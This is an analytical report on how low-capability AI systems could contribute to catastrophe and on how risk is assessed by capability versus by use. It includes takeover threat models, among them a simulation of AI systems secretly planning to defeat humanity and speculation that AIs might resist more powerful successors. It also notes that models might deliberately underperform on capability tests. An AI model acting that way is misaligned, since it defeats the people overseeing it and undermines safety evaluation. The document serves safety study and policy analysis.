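A system that performs well below a competent human at these tasks fails the first condition. A distorted world model can make it fail the third as well. If a system wrongly believes that a company's directors obey its emails, for example, its plans will rely on power it doesn't have.

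Carlsmith allows the advanced capability to come from many smaller systems working together, so weak systems could form a capable one. But they would have to cooperate, and incoherence makes that harder. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a LessWrong post by the user yrimon, distinguishes having a goal within one conversation from sharing a goal across all copies of a system. If each copy's goal depends mostly on its conversation, the copies will pursue different goals, and operators could use some of them to guard against others.

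Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system each push some outcome one unit up or down at random. Their combined push will typically be about √1,000, or 32 units, compared with 1,000 units if they all pushed the same way. This cancellation gives some protection against a takeover, though yrimon notes that people manage to pursue goals while confused and self-contradictory. It gives much less protection against accidents, because if 1,000 copies each break something different, the damage doesn't cancel out. And if the copies share a distorted but consistent world model, they may all push the same way.

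Carlsmith also explains why systems that don't seek power are less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. They can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. In this respect they are like nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. It is therefore hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain the problem in time.

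This is a good argument, but it assumes that people haven't already given the system a great deal of power, and that they have the time and ability to respond. The remaining routes to catastrophe mostly depend on one of these assumptions being false.

### Weapons and warning systems

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without any skill at gaining power if people connect it to something that can already kill millions, such as a nuclear warning system.

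On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. The system relied on a very simple and inaccurate model of the world and presented the warning as highly reliable, though it was not AI in the modern sense.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground-based radar also showed no missiles. Petrov later said he hadn't been certain. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had passed it on as genuine. Nobody knows, therefore, how close the false alarm came to causing a war.

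The false alarm did no harm because a person reviewed the warning before any response, and he had evidence that didn't come from the satellites. A second program that read the same satellite data might have raised the same false alarm. A person who had learned to trust the system might also have believed the warning, as the Patriot crews trusted theirs in 2003.

Even a very good check may fail over a long period. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every two years, and officers correctly reject 99 percent of them. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one of the 25 false alarms gets through is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 percent. If officers come to trust the system more and reject only 90 percent, the chance rises to about 93 percent. A false alarm that gets past one officer wouldn't necessarily lead to a launch.

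Similarly, a weak program that manages shipments between laboratories could mislabel a dangerous virus and send it to a building that isn't equipped to contain it. The program wouldn't need to know anything about viruses, because the virus would spread on its own. Bales notes that pathogens have leaked even from highly secure facilities, so a leak wouldn't be unprecedented. However, very few pathogens could kill millions.

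### Infrastructure that fails all at once

A failure is harder to contain when it happens everywhere at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that critical infrastructure relying on general-purpose AI could fail because of a weakness in the underlying model or its training. An unusual situation could trigger the weakness by accident, or an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Such a common-cause failure could affect systems across a whole country or more.

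Software with no intelligence has already caused widespread disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. But most services recovered within days, and the disruption fell far short of a breakdown of social order.

A similar failure would probably become catastrophic only if it lasted much longer or disrupted services that people can't survive without for long, such as water and power. A weak AI system can't stop its operators from switching it off, but switching it off helps little if they can no longer run the service without it. An electricity company that has dismissed the staff who knew how to balance the grid by hand may have to choose between keeping a faulty system running and causing a blackout.

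The main remedy in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* is a backup that doesn't rely on general-purpose AI. Such a backup would protect against a bad world model even if no one had identified the error.

There is very little basis for estimating how large such losses could be. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), the average size of losses from failures in infrastructure, energy or military systems is unknown, and so is the chance of extreme losses. The CrowdStrike failure shows that one mistake can spread very widely, but it provides little evidence of how often a much worse one would occur.

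### Harms that build on each other

A catastrophe might also build up from many smaller harms, none of which looks serious enough to justify a drastic response. Bales calls his version of this idea a polycrisis, and divides it into three claims:

1. **Harms:** AI will cause several different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
2. **Interaction:** together these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
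3. **Catastrophe:** the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

Weak systems could do a good deal to make the first claim true. Bales says that AI could increase accidents if it makes more errors than people but is cheap enough that organisations use it anyway. It could also increase them by making fewer but larger errors, if it runs systems in which one failure causes everything else to fail.

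For the second claim, Bales argues that some harms would reduce society's ability to deal with others. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments, while disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong. Wealthy people might be slow to act if they can protect themselves, for example by using private hospitals when public ones shut down. Repeated emergencies could exhaust the institutions that respond to them, as Covid did to parts of Britain's health service.

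To illustrate the last of these effects, suppose a government can do 100 units of emergency work in a week, and a cyberattack and a hospital shutdown would each require 60. It can deal fully with either one alone. If both happen in the same week, 20 units of work go undone, even though neither emergency is larger than it would be alone.

Interactions can also reduce harm. Dramatic accidents, Bales mentions, might lead to careful regulation that would prevent other harms. He leaves such effects aside because he is exploring how things could go badly wrong, so his argument doesn't show that harmful interactions are more likely than helpful ones.

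The third claim is the weakest, and Bales himself calls the pathways to catastrophe speculative: extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control as people hand over more decisions to AI, and a takeover made easier by a society already in crisis. His argument also assumes that AI will rapidly become more sophisticated and match or exceed people at many tasks. Weak systems could still contribute, since he expects people to delegate some tasks to AI because it is cheaper or faster, even where it is no better. But he doesn't argue that weak systems alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

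*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

A simple calculation shows how gradual weakening could have a sudden effect. Suppose each failure in a network causes r further failures on average. If r is less than 1, a single failure leads to an average total of

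1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

The average total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, only the size of the network limits it. Each small loss of spare capacity or trained staff may raise r only slightly, so the network can seem fairly safe until shortly before it becomes very fragile.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a fictional "perfect storm" in 2040. By then AI has filled public debate with fabricated evidence, weakened privacy and replaced nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, riots begin, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Small, previously manageable errors in other AI systems become worse in the chaos.

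In this story, weak systems make a crisis worse, but the cyberattack that starts the crisis would take considerable skill. Other parts, such as AI that helps people design deadlier pathogens, also require capable systems. Kasirzadeh's general point is that no single system needs to be powerful enough to destroy civilisation, and this applies better to weak AI than the story does.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid's economic effects showed. However, Covid also killed millions of people without causing a permanent collapse. This is evidence that a catastrophe in the sense used here is possible and that societies can survive one.

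Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor for early signs of instability. That is a reasonable response for a policymaker, but it doesn't make the scenario more probable.

### Mediocre AI everywhere

A pseudonymous online writer tells a story in which AI that is worse than human experts destroys civilisation. It begins with an architecture firm that replaces 99 percent of its architects with chatbots. The buildings look good in pictures, but they have mould, badly placed windows and, in one case, no boiler room. Developers keep buying the designs because they are cheap, and the defects mostly harm the people who have to live in the buildings.

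Other industries follow, backed by investors who need AI to succeed. Companies and politicians dismiss the experts' complaints as attempts to protect their jobs. As the experts disappear, new AI systems have fewer examples of good work to learn from, and they perform worse. Planes crash after an airline authority lays off 90 percent of its air traffic controllers. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for nuclear missiles and starts a war.

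The last step resembles the 1983 Soviet false alarm without Petrov. The AI is no better at causing harm at the end than at the beginning, but people have gradually removed everyone who could have recognised its errors. This answers Carlsmith's point that people would notice and correct the problem.

The writer considers the scenario very unlikely. It requires the public to accept bad AI, although many people already dislike the technology, and a small group to become powerful enough to ignore them. It also assumes that AI stops improving in most fields. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, that looks less plausible for the best systems, even if organisations continue to use cheaper ones. In its favour, the scenario requires much less capable AI than a takeover does, and it could happen even if the systems were trying to help.

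People would also have many chances to change course. Some firms would probably keep their experts and attract customers from those that didn't, and a few plane crashes would normally lead to an investigation. The scenario would end in nuclear war only if nearly all of these corrections failed.

### Slightly superhuman AI and incompetent people

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) argues that people who write about artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually assume humanity will respond fairly competently, so the AI in their scenarios has to be brilliant to win. If humanity responded less competently, a much less capable AI could succeed.

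Kendiukhov supports this with several real mistakes. At OpenAI, for example, a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward during training, which is an extreme case of a consistent error. The people rating the model's outputs had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

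Kendiukhov wants people to study scenarios such as a government ordering a company to switch off its safety measures, or people openly helping a hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable. In one example, AI systems and human sympathisers slowly develop a dangerous virus and document some of the work in public, but nobody with the power to stop them does.

This argument only partly supports the case against weak AI. Kendiukhov describes the systems as "slightly-above-human-level" in relevant fields and able to do new scientific work, so they are not low-capability by the definition used here. The argument does show that the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous depends on how well people defend themselves, but not that this level could fall below that of a competent human.

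A commenter on the post doubted that such systems would kill everyone. If AI can't rapidly improve itself, the commenter argued, many possible disasters would be large enough to disrupt chip factories and research laboratories while leaving survivors. One example was an internet so full of scams, faulty code and low-quality text that people return to paper. Such a disaster would be partly self-limiting, because AI development depends on the factories and networks it would damage.

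### Why the worst planner might attack first

Weak systems with bad world models might even make a catastrophe less likely by acting too early and alerting people to the danger. This idea is called the Leeroy Jenkins principle, after a video game player famous for charging into battle before his team was ready. Its author, who also wrote the story about mediocre AI, tested it with a simulation.

In the simulation, 1,000 AI systems secretly plan to defeat humanity. Each one estimates how many years of preparation would give it, say, an 80 percent chance of winning, and attacks after that many years. The correct answer is 10 years. The estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so they are right on average and about two-thirds are within two years of the correct answer.

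The typical estimate doesn't matter, because the system with the lowest estimate attacks first. Among 1,000 estimates, the lowest is on average about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean:

10 − 3.24 × 2 ≈ 3.5 years.

That system attacks with about a third of the preparation it needs and will probably fail. The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups. The last column gives the chance that every system waits at least 10 years, which is (1/2)^n for n systems.

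| Number of systems | Average lowest estimate | Chance that the first attack isn't too early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

The writer finds this reassuring because a failed attack would be a warning shot, an event that reveals the danger without destroying humanity. A system that badly overestimates its own strength would in effect expose the others, and its attack could frighten governments into cooperating and restricting AI before a system that plans better was ready. People might still die in the attack, so the argument is reassuring about human extinction but much less so about serious harm.

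In a second version, companies release new models over five years. The preparation each new model needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the models' estimates become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. The early, inaccurate models were released too far ahead for the later ones to catch up.

The result can change if progress is fast compared with the early models' errors. When the writer spread the releases over 50 years and had the necessary preparation fall from 100 years to 1, the later models were ready before the early ones attacked. The early models still underestimated the preparation they needed, but their estimates were still many decades. When the necessary preparation started at 70 years instead of 100, the first attack again came too early.

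The argument is weaker if there are only a few systems, as the table shows. The number of independent systems may also be much smaller than the number of copies. If all 1,000 copies run the same model and make the same estimate, they behave like a single system, which has a 50 percent chance of waiting long enough.

The systems might also wait until they are almost certain to win, but the writer replies that some would act sooner, since a system that expects people to discover or replace it has a reason to gamble. Yrimon similarly suggests that AI systems might desperately try to prevent the release of more powerful successors that don't share their goals. A commenter doubted this, saying that a system might well help to improve itself without knowing whether its goals would survive.

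A clumsy attack might also lead people to conclude that AI is too incompetent to threaten them. The writer expects a series of increasingly serious attacks to correct this impression. Kendiukhov is much less hopeful and considers it plausible that people would ignore or play down early warnings, even after deaths. The value of a warning shot depends largely on which of them is right about how people would react. The simulation can't show this because it stops at the first attack.

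It also assumes that a failed takeover attempt would not be catastrophic, but a system that released a virus far too early to take control of anything could still kill millions.

### Which routes rest on evidence

The route through weapons and warning systems has the best evidence. Crude systems have mistaken harmless events for nuclear attacks, and Patriot crews have fired on false warnings. It is conjecture that a government would let a weak system act on such a warning, or would weaken the human check until it no longer worked. If a government did either, the system's lack of ability would offer almost no protection.

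There is also good evidence that a single error can disable many computers at once, but no evidence that this has ever caused a catastrophe. The severity would depend on details of the power grids, hospitals and water systems affected, such as whether staff can still run them by hand. Engineers could investigate these details in advance.

The case for interacting harms is more speculative. Research supports some of the individual links, such as the one between inequality and unrest, but nobody has observed the whole chain. Both Bales and Kasirzadeh also rely on fairly capable AI at important points. The mediocre-AI scenario requires less AI capability but many more human failures. The simulation of early attacks uses invented numbers and assumes that the systems aim to attack.

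Low-capability AI systems could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, mainly where people have connected them to something with enormous destructive power or can no longer work without them. There is no good evidence that they could cause one in any other way, and nobody has enough data to put a useful probability on either case.

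## How the risk is assessed by capability and by use

If a weak system is dangerous mostly because of what people connect it to, a test of its abilities can easily miss the danger. The largest AI companies nevertheless build their main safety policies around such tests. Carmakers, and to some extent European lawmakers, start from what people will use a system for and who could get hurt.

### Capability thresholds

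A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model could open up new routes to severe harm, it reaches "Critical", and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

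In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A program that sometimes recommends the wrong drug dose meets some of these criteria, since its errors are plausible and measurable and a death is irremediable. But medication errors are not new, and a few deaths at one hospital are probably not "severe" in OpenAI's sense. The framework therefore excludes such programs by design.

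Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. It wants to set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. These weaknesses matter little for a weak hospital program, which would fall far below any such limit however well OpenAI measured its abilities.

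Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to covering weak systems. One entry in its table, under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", depends partly on use. That entry applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The policy includes sabotage that happens "either deliberately or inadvertently".

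A weak system could meet the entry's requirements for reliance and access, but the entry also requires a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed action and for subterfuge, which a dosing program lacks. Anthropic's policy as a whole covers only catastrophic risks, and the company deals with other harms separately.

Anthropic also has a usage policy, which it changed in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that high-risk uses of Claude models in health, law and finance now require a person with the authority to review and change the model's recommendations. When a model takes physical actions on its own, a qualified person has to watch and be able to stop it. These rules address ordinary accidents much better than a capability threshold does, but a company can avoid them by using a small open-weight model instead.

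The capability approach has spread from company policies into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a further law. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block the model. The proposal concerns frontier models, so it would leave most weak systems to other rules.

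### The inability argument, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how an AI developer could write one. They define a catastrophe as, for example, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, a lower bar than the millions of deaths used here. The simplest of their arguments is the inability argument, which has six steps:

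1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted the system.
2. The team designs safe "proxy tasks" that the system should be able to do if it could carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the tasks, even after finetuning on examples of people doing them.
4. Finetuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
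5. The system won't gain the ability while it is in use, through learning or through changes that people make to it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers or the AI would be.

One example is an AI that breaks into a laboratory's servers to copy a more powerful model. The proxy task is to find weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information. A system that can't do this easier task is very unlikely to manage the whole break-in.

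The finetuning in step 3 matters because a model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass. It may need a better prompt, and a more advanced model might deliberately do badly. Finetuning can also fail to bring out an ability, for instance if there are too few examples or the model would have succeeded by a different method. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing easier versions of each task. They consider GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is so far from having any dangerous ability.

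Step 5 is harder for open-weight models because a company can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded and may be finetuning. It therefore needs a larger safety margin before release than it would for a model on its own servers, which it can keep testing and can withdraw.

The argument that a system is too incapable to cause serious harm is strong for weapons design or a takeover, because these require many steps and a system that lacks an ability needed for one of them can't succeed on its own. Clymer and colleagues think capability tests could provide strong evidence for this argument, though they expect it to fail for very capable systems.

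The argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability proves almost nothing about accidents, because it depends on the assumption that harm requires some special ability. A dosing program needs no special ability to give a wrong dose, and if it fails a test of dose calculation, the failure is evidence of danger.

The tests also use finetuning to find the best a model can do, because that is what matters when assessing a weapons risk. Assessing a hospital program requires knowing how well it usually performs and how badly it can perform. If a model answers 70 percent of dosing questions correctly as installed and 95 percent after finetuning, the higher score overstates the accuracy of the program the hospital is using.

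Clymer and colleagues illustrate the argument with a robber who can't steal a diamond because he is an infant. But an infant could still lose a diamond that someone handed him, and an AI system too weak to take control of something important could still cause harm if people put it in charge.

The argument's conclusion that the system can't cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting" is broader than its six steps support. A defender could read it as covering accidents, but the steps start from strategies that somebody pursues, and an accident isn't a strategy. The word "realistic" also depends on an assumption about how the system is used. GPT-2 seems harmless partly because nobody would connect it to a missile warning system.

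Clymer and colleagues address accidental failures under what they call trustworthiness arguments, which are arguments that a system behaves well even though it could do great harm. One obstacle to making such an argument is the "black swan", a rare input that makes the system fail catastrophically. If one input in 100,000 has this effect and testers try 10,000 inputs, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding none. A system that handles a million inputs a day would receive about ten such inputs.

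Under one proposed approach, developers rely first on a system's inability to cause harm, then on control measures such as monitoring, and on trustworthiness only as systems become more powerful. That order doesn't work for a weak system in a dangerous position. Its lack of ability offers no protection against accidents, so developers need good evidence that it behaves reliably, or effective checks on its output, from its first day in service.

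*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will stop being the main part of safety cases as systems cross dangerous thresholds, and Astra has now crossed one. These arguments will remain available longest for the weakest systems, but they are least informative there because the most likely harms from those systems are accidents.

### Hazard, exposure and severity

Assessment by use starts with a hazard, a situation that could hurt someone. The assessor estimates its severity (how bad the injury could be) and people's exposure to it (how often the situation arises). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults, adds controllability, which is how easily a driver or someone else nearby can prevent the injury.

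ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that are working as designed, such as a camera system that fails to recognise an object in unusual conditions. It calls the system's weakness a functional insufficiency and the condition that exposes it a triggering condition. A distorted world model fits the description of a functional insufficiency well.

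*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies the standard to a car that passes a row of parked vehicles. The functional insufficiency is that the car can't correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians it can't see. This results from a gap in the specification, which didn't state that hidden areas may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. If the car uses machine learning, the analysis leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled examples of hidden areas.

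Consider an invented case. A driverless shuttle carries passengers around a town, and a small model decides which surfaces it can drive on. The model learned from recordings made in dry weather and light rain. On three days a year, heavy rain floods an underpass that the shuttle goes through 40 times a day. An assessor using ISO 21448 might reason as follows:

- **Functional insufficiency:** the model can't tell deep standing water from wet asphalt.
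- **Gap in the specification:** the list of operating conditions includes rain but not floods.
- **Triggering condition:** the underpass is flooded when the shuttle arrives.
- **Severity:** passengers could drown.
- **Controllability:** very low, because there is no driver.
- **Exposure:** about 120 flooded trips a year.

The standard then calls for changes that reduce the risk. Suppose the operator retrains the model on labelled pictures of floods, and it then misses one flood in 100. The vehicle would still drive into deep water about 1.2 times a year. If the operator adds a water gauge that closes the route and fails one time in 200, the figure falls to 0.006, or about one trip in 170 years.

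That figure is valid only if the failures are independent. The true risk could be far higher if the storm that floods the underpass also cuts power to the gauge.

No dangerous-capability test would have found this hazard, because the model can only classify surfaces. ISO 21448 helps, but only if somebody thinks of floods. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) highlights the value of test data that covers different weather, seasons and times of day, which would make testers more likely to find the hazard.

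Assessors can also automate part of the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that builds layouts in a simulator, with features such as clutter or narrow passages, and records any layout that makes the vehicle break a safety limit. This kind of search can find dangerous combinations that people would overlook, but it misses hazards such as floods if the simulator doesn't model them.

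Setting targets is also a problem. For vehicles that drive themselves at least some of the time, ISO 21448 suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard as vague about how to do this. In the shuttle example, an operator who wanted no more than one accident in 1,000 years would have to decide how much of the improvement should come from the model and how much from the gauge.

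### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, based mainly on capability, and another for high-risk systems, based on use.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had basic duties since August 2025, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also add models below that threshold.

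A small model is nowhere near the line. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 4 billion parameters that learned from 10 trillion tokens would have needed

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²³ operations,

about 40 times less than the threshold. Narrow finetuning adds very little to this total, even though it can do broad damage to a model's behaviour.

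The high-risk rules cover AI of any size that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, or has a listed sensitive use, such as deciding who gets a job or ranking emergency calls. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy. The amendment of July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

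The Act's data rules, its most relevant provisions for disordered training data, require datasets to be relevant, representative enough for their purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. These rules are useful, but they don't distinguish between kinds of error. A developer could remove most of the scattered mistakes but leave in one consistent false rule, which would make the dataset cleaner but might make the model more dangerous.

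The table shows roughly how the Act treats several kinds of system.

| System | General-purpose track | High-risk track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier language model | Systemic-risk duties | Only in a high-risk use |
| Small language model that ranks emergency calls | Basic duties for the model's developer | Yes |
| Small companion chatbot | Basic duties for the model's developer | Usually not |
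| Classifier in an air defence system | None | None; the Act excludes military systems |
| Trading program with hand-written rules | None | None; probably not AI under the Act |

A small model in a dangerous position therefore falls under the high-risk rules if its use is on the list. The last three rows resemble the systems in the Chai, Patriot and Knight Capital cases, and the high-risk rules would probably not have covered any of the three. Other laws may apply, such as financial regulation or military safety rules.

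The Act also exempts some systems whose use is on the list, if they only do preparatory or narrow procedural work and don't materially influence a decision. That is sensible if people make up their own minds. But the experiments on AI advice suggest that people often follow a suggestion without judging it, so a system officially limited to giving advice may in practice determine the decision.

Another gap is that the high-risk rules will mostly not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless someone significantly changes their design. A scheduling program whose assumptions have become outdated may be exempt because nobody has changed it.

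### Attempts to join the two approaches

Some research combines what a system can do with what people let it do. In a report on how people could lose control of AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody yet knows which abilities would be enough for this to happen, or at what level. They recommend concentrating on three things outside the system:

- its deployment context, meaning what people use it for and where
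- its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to it
- its permissions, meaning what it has authorisation to do with them

Their example of context is an AI system used by the military. A system that only transcribes archived documents poses a very different risk from one that helps select targets. They illustrate the difference between affordances and permissions with a system that can reach a social media site and read posts, but is not authorised to publish any.

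For each affordance, they recommend checking whether the task requires it and what else it would allow the system to do, then granting the fewest permissions that suffice. They also think people should reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

This advice may work even better for weak systems than for the advanced ones it was written for. The worry about a very capable AI is that it could persuade people to give it more access or find a way around the limits. A dosing program can do neither, so a hard limit on the dose it can order will hold until a person removes it.

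Stix and colleagues also recognise that a system can cause disaster without a wrong goal. They call this a "pure malfunction", and believe such malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment. Their example involves GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are very weak by current standards. When users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", a model explained the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it.

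Stix and colleagues define a pure malfunction as a system ceasing to function as intended. This category fits bad world models only roughly, because a model that learned a false rule in training may never have functioned as intended. ISO 21448 describes that situation better.

Their framework also leaves out most of the harm that weak systems do. They sort events by severity and by how hard the events are to stop. The mildest group, "deviation", covers harm too small or too easy to contain to count as a national-level event. They set this group aside to concentrate on larger losses of control. Most or all of the cases described earlier, including the deaths, would count as deviation.

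The AI Risk Repository, by contrast, has a category that directly covers weak systems. Slattery and colleagues call it "lack of capability or robustness" and define it as a failure to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which can have significant consequences in critical applications. The repository also has a category for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't rate how likely or severe its risks are. An assessor can therefore use it as a checklist, but not to decide which of the two categories deserves more attention.

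The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, similarly treats reliability problems and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction. It lists invented information, faulty code and misleading advice as reliability problems, and warns that agents pose greater risks because people have less chance to intervene. According to the report, current methods reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

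Incident reporting could connect the two approaches by showing which systems hurt people. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but only from developers of frontier models.

A weak system outside the high-risk list falls under neither rule. Even for a system on the list, a report depends on someone connecting the harm to the AI. The European duty will probably also have little effect before December 2027, because it applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

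### What each approach does well

A major practical advantage of capability tests is that a developer can run them before release, when it can still decide not to publish the model, and without knowing what people will use the model for. If 10,000 organisations download a model, one good test of whether it can help to build a weapon covers all of them. Such a test also targets the harms that would be hardest to recover from.

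Assessing every use would take 10,000 separate assessments. Small organisations with no safety staff would have to do many of them, and some would do them badly or not at all. Assessors also have to foresee how a model will be used. A model sold for summarising letters may end up summarising patients' records in a clinic, where leaving out an allergy could be fatal.

Still, assessors can find the hazard in the flooded underpass or the clinic only by looking at how the system is used. This approach also has a better record, since industries such as carmaking have long used it.

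Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering can deal with mistakes. In effect, this leaves AI developers to guard against misuse and takeover, and hospitals, carmakers and their regulators to guard against accidents. This is reasonable, since testing every spam filter for its ability to design weapons would be wasteful. Anthropic similarly recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work. But the arrangement protects people only where someone does guard against accidents. When a developer finds that a model is below every threshold, a buyer may wrongly take this to mean that the model is safe to rely on.

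### What an assessor could test now

An assessor could already check several properties of a system's data and world model, mostly at low cost. The table lists some of these checks and their main limits.

| Property | Possible test | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the data | Compare a random sample of records with an independent source | Needs a source that doesn't share the errors |
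| Whether the errors are consistent | Sort the errors found by form, device, clerk and date | Misses patterns that nobody looks for |
| Coverage of rare conditions | Count the examples of each dangerous condition | Somebody has to think of the condition |
| Consistency between runs | Ask the same question many times | Can't detect a stable false belief |
| Consistency across wordings | Change details that shouldn't affect the answer | Covers only the changes tried |
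| Coherence of probabilities | Check that they add up, now and after new evidence | Coherent probabilities can still be wrong |
| Structure of the world model | Test whether different routes to the same state lead to the same answers | Needs complete rules for the true world |
| Accuracy on decisions | Compare decisions with known right answers, especially after small disturbances | Right answers may be scarce or late |

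The check for consistent errors deserves more use because training is least likely to filter these errors out. Suppose 2 percent of a hospital's records are wrong and an assessor checks 300 at random, finding about six errors. If the hospital uses ten forms equally often and errors are spread evenly between them, the chance that all six come from one form is one in 100,000. Six errors from the same form would therefore be a strong sign of a consistent fault, and finding it would take only a few hundred checks.

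Rare failures take many more tests to rule out than common ones. If a system passes all n independent tests, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the assessor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Few small organisations could afford this if an expert had to check every answer.

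Assessors could also measure how many errors people catch. A hospital could insert deliberately wrong recommendations into a dosing program's output, with a separate safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and count how many the staff notice. This would show whether human review works at that hospital, not just whether it is required.

Assessors have no established way to tell from a dataset which of its errors will change a decision, and nobody can list every triggering condition in advance. Assessors also lack a complete count of the weak systems already used where a single wrong output could kill someone, so even with perfect tests they wouldn't know everywhere to run them.
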